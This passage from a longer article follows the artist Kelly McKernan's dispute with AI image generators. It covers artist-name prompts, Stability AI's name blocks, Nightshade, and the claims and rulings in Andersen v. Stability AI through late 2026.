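To exploit this, users had to know which names worked, and Midjourney helped them start. In February 2022 its head, David Holz, told users on Discord that the program's dictionary of styles was "mostly artist names", about 4,000 of them, and posted a link to a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's "Artists" tab, the Midjourney Names List, had over 4,700 names.

The copy of the list attached to the complaint looks hastily compiled from websites. It includes game consoles such as the Dreamcast and ColecoVision, an entry for "If magazine June 1954", and "Fred Fields[8]", where someone seems to have copied a footnote number along with the name. Rutkowski appears twice, as Greg and as Grzegorz. The list shows that Midjourney promoted artists' names as style words, but it is poor evidence that the model had learned any particular artist's style.

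The plaintiffs name five of their number who are on the list, and McKernan isn't one of them. McKernan's name did appear in several collections that users made for each other:

- a shared spreadsheet of thousands of artists whom Midjourney could imitate
- a study of Midjourney's version 4, with the prompt "Art by" and each artist's name
- a similar study of Stable Diffusion XL
- a study of the first Stable Diffusion with more than 1,781 artists, which used three prompts for a portrait and three for a building in a landscape

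Such collections let people choose a style from sample pictures, so a user could pick McKernan's name without having seen any of the artist's paintings. Midjourney's public channels probably helped spread the name too, because anyone who liked a picture could copy its prompt, including the names in it.

The plaintiffs cite a report that people had used Rutkowski's name over 400,000 times, about 33 times the NPR figure for McKernan. Alphonse Mucha came first in Kapwing's more recent count of Midjourney prompts, so Rutkowski must have had fewer than Mucha on that platform.

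### Blocked names

By November 2023, McKernan's name no longer worked in DreamStudio, Stability AI's website for Stable Diffusion. Entering it, or the names of Sarah Andersen or Karla Ortiz, produced the message "Something isn't quite right with your prompts." The plaintiffs say that all three names had worked before the lawsuit, and that Stability AI blocked the names to obstruct the investigation of their claims.

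Given the timing, Stability AI probably blocked McKernan's name because of the lawsuit, but it may have had another motive. McKernan had asked companies to stop using their art this way, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to prevent further imitations. The block shows that Stability AI could refuse an artist's name. McKernan's name still worked in Runway's and Midjourney's products.

This kind of block only checks the words in a prompt. It doesn't change what the model has learned, so it has no effect on people who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers. It also doesn't stop anyone from describing the style or naming a similar artist. The plaintiffs say that after Stability AI prohibited Rutkowski's name, its researcher Katherine Crowson suggested similar artists' names on Twitter on 24 November 2022, and that Mostaque shared her advice.

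That month, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a new text encoder, OpenCLIP. Rutkowski's name may have lost some of its effect because OpenCLIP had learned less about it than OpenAI's CLIP had. If so, the name was still allowed in prompts rather than blocked, but it no longer pointed as clearly to his style. The change didn't last. The plaintiffs cite a headline from the news site Decrypt that reads "AI Artists Brought Him Back".

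## From public complaint to lawsuit

McKernan was already suing Stability AI when the company blocked McKernan's name. The federal lawsuit came a few weeks after McKernan's social media post.

### The post and the invitation

McKernan had already been complaining on Twitter and talking to other artists when they wrote the post in December 2022. In the *Click Here* episode from MIT CSAIL Alliances, they summarised it as saying that they were a small artist, that the imitations were affecting their work and career, and that "this is really not OK with me." The post went viral and reached Karla Ortiz, an artist known for her advocacy. Ortiz said she was helping to gather artists for a possible class action and asked if McKernan was interested, and McKernan recalled answering "absolutely."

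In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. McKernan, Ortiz and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen filed theirs on 13 January 2023, at most six weeks after the post. McKernan became a plaintiff because of the post, but Ortiz was already organising the case before she contacted McKernan, so the lawsuit would probably have gone ahead anyway.

McKernan told Creative Bloq that they had felt hopeless before joining, and that the lawsuit gave them "a ton of purpose".

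### What McKernan wanted from the companies

"I do not have any issues with AI," McKernan said in the same interview. They thought it could make people's work easier, but objected to companies building image generators from pictures collected without asking. Besides an opt-in rule, McKernan wanted artists to be able to license their work and to be paid and credited if a generator used it.

Credit is harder to arrange than payment. McKernan complained that generated pictures often don't name the artists behind them. But the top result in a search for McKernan's name was a blog post that did credit them, in a way, since its title said the picture was in their style. Credit would only help if it also made clear that McKernan hadn't made the picture.

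The *Click Here* episode also features Ed Newton-Rex, who licensed all the training data for his music company Jukedeck. He later led Stability AI's audio team but left because he disagreed with training on copyrighted work without consent. Jukedeck shows that a company can license its training data, though licensing a dataset as large as LAION-5B would involve far more copyright owners.

Creative Bloq's interviewer also told McKernan that some people see AI as just another tool, like Photoshop. McKernan replied, "AI is not a tool, it's a plagiarism slot machine." They said there was no way to know how the program weighed the words in a prompt, or whether the user or the algorithm contributed more to a picture. Results do vary from one try to the next, as with a slot machine, but people who run Stable Diffusion themselves can fix the starting noise and get the same picture again.

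The word "plagiarism" is more contentious. The lawyer Kate Downing has argued that an output draws on everything in the training data, so it is hard to say that the output copies one artist. This fits how diffusion models learn, but a user who puts McKernan's name in a prompt is asking for features the model has linked to that name.

Some users of image generators accuse artists who object of gatekeeping. A consent rule could indeed make these programs worse or more expensive for people who can't paint. But the accusation fits McKernan less well, because McKernan teaches illustration and asked for permission and payment rather than a ban.

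### Lost income and Nightshade

The host of *Click Here* blamed AI for the fall in McKernan's yearly income from about $32,000 to about $22,000. McKernan believed that AI had caused at least some of the drop, but told Creative Bloq, "I can't say for certain how much of that is due to AI."

In early 2024 McKernan was also among the first artists to defend their art with Nightshade, a program that changes a picture in ways people can't see but that mislead a model trained on it. Later research found that such protection is unreliable. In 2025 computer scientists presented LightShed, a program that can detect Nightshade's changes and remove much of their effect.

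### The first complaint

The January 2023 complaint accused Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt of copyright infringement, unfair competition, removing copyright information and misusing the artists' names. It also accused DeviantArt of breaking its contract with its members. The plaintiffs said developers had used over thirty of McKernan's works as training images, fewer than the fifty or so McKernan mentioned in interviews.

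On 30 October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the companies' requests to dismiss the case (*Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2023). At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Orrick found the complaint "defective in numerous respects" and dismissed most of it, but he let the plaintiffs rewrite many of the claims. The only claim to survive was Andersen's claim that Stability AI had infringed her copyright by copying her pictures for training.

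### Why McKernan's copyright claim failed

McKernan's copyright claim failed because they hadn't registered their work with the US Copyright Office. American artists own the copyright in a painting as soon as they make it, but they generally have to register it before they can sue for infringement. Ortiz's work wasn't registered either. The artists' lawyers didn't dispute this, and told Orrick at a hearing in July 2023 that they weren't making copyright claims for either artist. He dismissed both artists' copyright claims with prejudice, so they can't bring them again.

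The Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024) describes the three artists' works as registered, but the order shows that McKernan's and Ortiz's were not. In Open Legal Blog Archive's *Case Update* (2023), the attorney Tom James wrote that it would have been nice if the drafters had paid more attention to registration.

Ortiz later got partly around the problem by registering some works after the first complaint and then suing Runway, which the plaintiffs added as a defendant in November 2023. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's complaint from that month lists no registrations for McKernan. When McKernan said on *Click Here* in early 2024, "I can confidently say I feel very infringed," they no longer had a copyright claim of their own.

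### Why copyright doesn't protect a style

Registration would not have given McKernan control over their style. Copyright protects how an artist expresses an idea in a particular picture, but not the idea or the technique. Anyone may paint women woven into dense patterns in watercolour, as long as they don't copy "Lady of Light" or another painting. If the law protected styles, the first artist to work in one could stop later artists from using it. McKernan also benefits from the freedom to borrow styles, since they take inspiration from Art Nouveau.

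The plaintiffs therefore focus on copying, arguing that developers copied whole pictures for training and that the trained models still contain them. The companies have a strong interest in describing any resemblance as stylistic. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that they did so in another case in October 2026, arguing that the outputs copied only a photographic "look".

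### The claim over names

California's right of publicity lets people object when a company uses their name commercially without consent. This seems closer to what McKernan had noticed in 2022 than copyright does. But the plaintiffs told Orrick that they were objecting to companies using artists' names to advertise products, not to users typing those names into prompts.

Orrick dismissed this claim because the complaint gave no facts showing that any of the companies had advertised with McKernan's, Andersen's or Ortiz's name. The plaintiffs could rewrite it, but broadening it to cover artistic style would have been risky because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights. Orrick thought the companies had made a strong argument that copyright law overrode a claim to a style. The lawyers narrowed the claim to advertising, which left out the prompts through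 which McKernan had discovered the problem.

### What happened to McKernan's other claims

The November 2023 complaint added seven artists and replaced the publicity claims with trademark claims against Midjourney, which did not include McKernan. Orrick ruled on the new complaint on 12 August 2024, in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024). McKernan had three kinds of claim left:

| McKernan's claim | Against | Orrick's decision |
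|---|---|---|
| removing copyright information | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | dismissed with prejudice |
| unjust enrichment | all four companies | dismissed, with one more chance to rewrite it |
| breach of contract | DeviantArt | dismissed with prejudice |

The first claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts removing details such as an artist's name or a work's title when this would help someone infringe copyright. The caption "Lady of Light by kellymckernan" contains both. Orrick followed another judge in his district, who had held that the rule applies only to identical copies. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Stable Diffusion produced an identical copy of any of their works, so the claim failed. Orrick acknowledged that the law was unsettled and that a court in Texas had disagreed. His reading makes this kind of claim difficult for artists like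 McKernan, who mostly found imitations that differed from their paintings.

The artists claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that the companies had profited unfairly from their works. Orrick found that copyright law overrode this claim. The artists' lawyers argued that the claim was really about their clients' "artistic personas" and the use of their names in prompts. That would have fit McKernan's experience better, but Orrick pointed out that this argument wasn't in the complaint.

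The contract claim concerned the terms of DeviantArt, where McKernan had been a member for twenty years. Under those terms, members let the site use their pictures only to make them available there. The plaintiffs argued that DeviantArt went beyond this by offering an image generator trained on those pictures. Orrick disagreed, because DeviantArt hadn't collected the training data and nothing in the terms stopped it from using a program that others had trained.

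The copyright claims of the artists with registered works survived against all four companies. Orrick accepted that a model might contain pictures in mathematical form and left the question to be settled with evidence. He also said unregistered works could help make the plaintiffs' theories plausible. So although McKernan couldn't sue over their own paintings, those paintings could support the other artists' claims.

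### False endorsement and trade dress

The trademark claims rest on the Lanham Act, a federal law that also covers misleading uses of a person's name or the look of a product. Andersen, Ortiz, Grzegorz Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye, the five plaintiffs on the Midjourney Names List, brought these claims. McKernan wasn't on the list, so the claims did not cover McKernan's name or the look of their art.

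False endorsement means using someone's name in a way that is likely to make customers think the person sponsors or approves of a product. The plaintiffs point to the Names List and to Midjourney's use of their names in its public showcase of pictures. Midjourney replied that a list of names doesn't suggest endorsement, and that its head, David Holz, had said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering. Orrick did not decide whether a reasonably careful customer would be misled, leaving that question for a later stage.

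Trade dress is the distinctive look by which customers recognise whose product they are buying. The plaintiffs have to describe this look concretely, and it can't be merely functional. For Kaye, they described three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked in thin lines, each showing a small moment in her life. They argue that CLIP works as a "trade dress database" that Midjourney can use to recreate such a look.

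The trade dress claim is the more ambitious of the two because it could protect something very close to a style. Midjourney objected that the artists wanted a monopoly over common artistic elements. Orrick let the claim proceed, but noted a legal treatise's view that courts have "almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. He thought the alleged role of CLIP and Midjourney's use of the artists' names made this case different enough to justify examining the evidence.

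McKernan could probably have described their look as clearly as Kaye's was. But both claims relied heavily on Midjourney's own use of the artists' names, while most of McKernan's evidence was about what users had done.

### How McKernan dropped out of the case

The plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen plaintiffs file 2d amended complaint* (2024) reports that the complaint left out the contract and unjust enrichment claims but kept the DMCA claims, even though Orrick had dismissed them. The plaintiffs hoped an appeals court would reject the identical-copy rule in a separate case against GitHub.

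Mondaq's *Andersen Plaintiffs Strategically Dismiss 1202(b) Claims Pending Interlocutory Appeal in GitHub Case* reports that the plaintiffs withdrew the DMCA claims. In return, the companies agreed not to use the withdrawal against the plaintiffs if they asked Orrick to reconsider after a successful appeal in the GitHub case. The withdrawal left McKernan with no active claims.

In October 2025, the two sides filed a *Joint Status Report* (2025) that lists eight plaintiffs. McKernan and Hawke Southworth are missing. The report doesn't explain why, but they were the only two of the original ten with neither a registered work nor a place on the Names List:

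| Artists | Registered works before the lawsuit | On the Names List | Plaintiffs in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen, Brom, Kaye | yes | yes | yes |
| Gregory Manchess, Jingna Zhang, Adam Ellis | yes | no | yes |
| Ortiz, Rutkowski | no | yes | yes |
| McKernan, Southworth | no | no | no |

McKernan therefore probably left because they had no claims left, not because they had changed their mind. They could still benefit from the lawsuit as a class member. The November 2023 complaint proposed a class of everyone in the United States who owned the copyright in a work used for training, whether or not they had registered it. McKernan would belong to that class if the plaintiffs have kept the definition and Orrick approves it. A successful GitHub appeal might also let McKernan revive the DMCA claim, but PayAuthors' October 2026 summary of the case lists only the copyright and Lanham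 Act claims.

### The case in December 2026

Two rulings have limited the evidence available to the plaintiffs. In June 2025, the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) allowed Midjourney to withhold training datasets that did not come from LAION. The plaintiffs had called Midjourney's datasets some of the most important evidence in the case. Two months later, Orrick (2025), in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, upheld a decision barring the plaintiffs' expert Ben Zhao from seeing the companies' highly confidential material, though he can still testify. Zhao's laboratory developed Nightshade, and the court objected to his release of tools meant to disrupt the companies' products.

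The trial has also slipped. In December 2025, it was due to start on 5 April 2027, according to the parties' joint letter in *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025). PayAuthors reports that Orrick's latest schedule, from 28 September 2026, has no trial date:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| opening expert reports | 8 December 2026 |
| end of expert evidence-gathering | 12 April 2027 |
| requests for class certification and summary judgment | 17 June 2027 |
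| hearing on both | 29 September 2027 |

Class certification would allow the remaining plaintiffs to represent other artists. Summary judgment would let Orrick decide claims without a trial if the important facts weren't in dispute. He wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays, and on 6 October he refused a request for extra time for one part of evidence-gathering.

Other rulings on AI training have been mixed. In June 2025, two federal judges in Orrick's district found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books to train language models, so they didn't need permission for the training. The Anthropic ruling didn't excuse the company's library of pirated books, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports the settlement that followed. The judge in the Meta case also suggested that training might often be unlawful if the output flooded the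 market for the originals, an argument that evidence of lost commissions could support. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, a High Court judge in London ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim over the training itself. None of these rulings binds Orrick, but the London judge rejected an idea close to the plaintiffs' argument that the model contains copies of their work.
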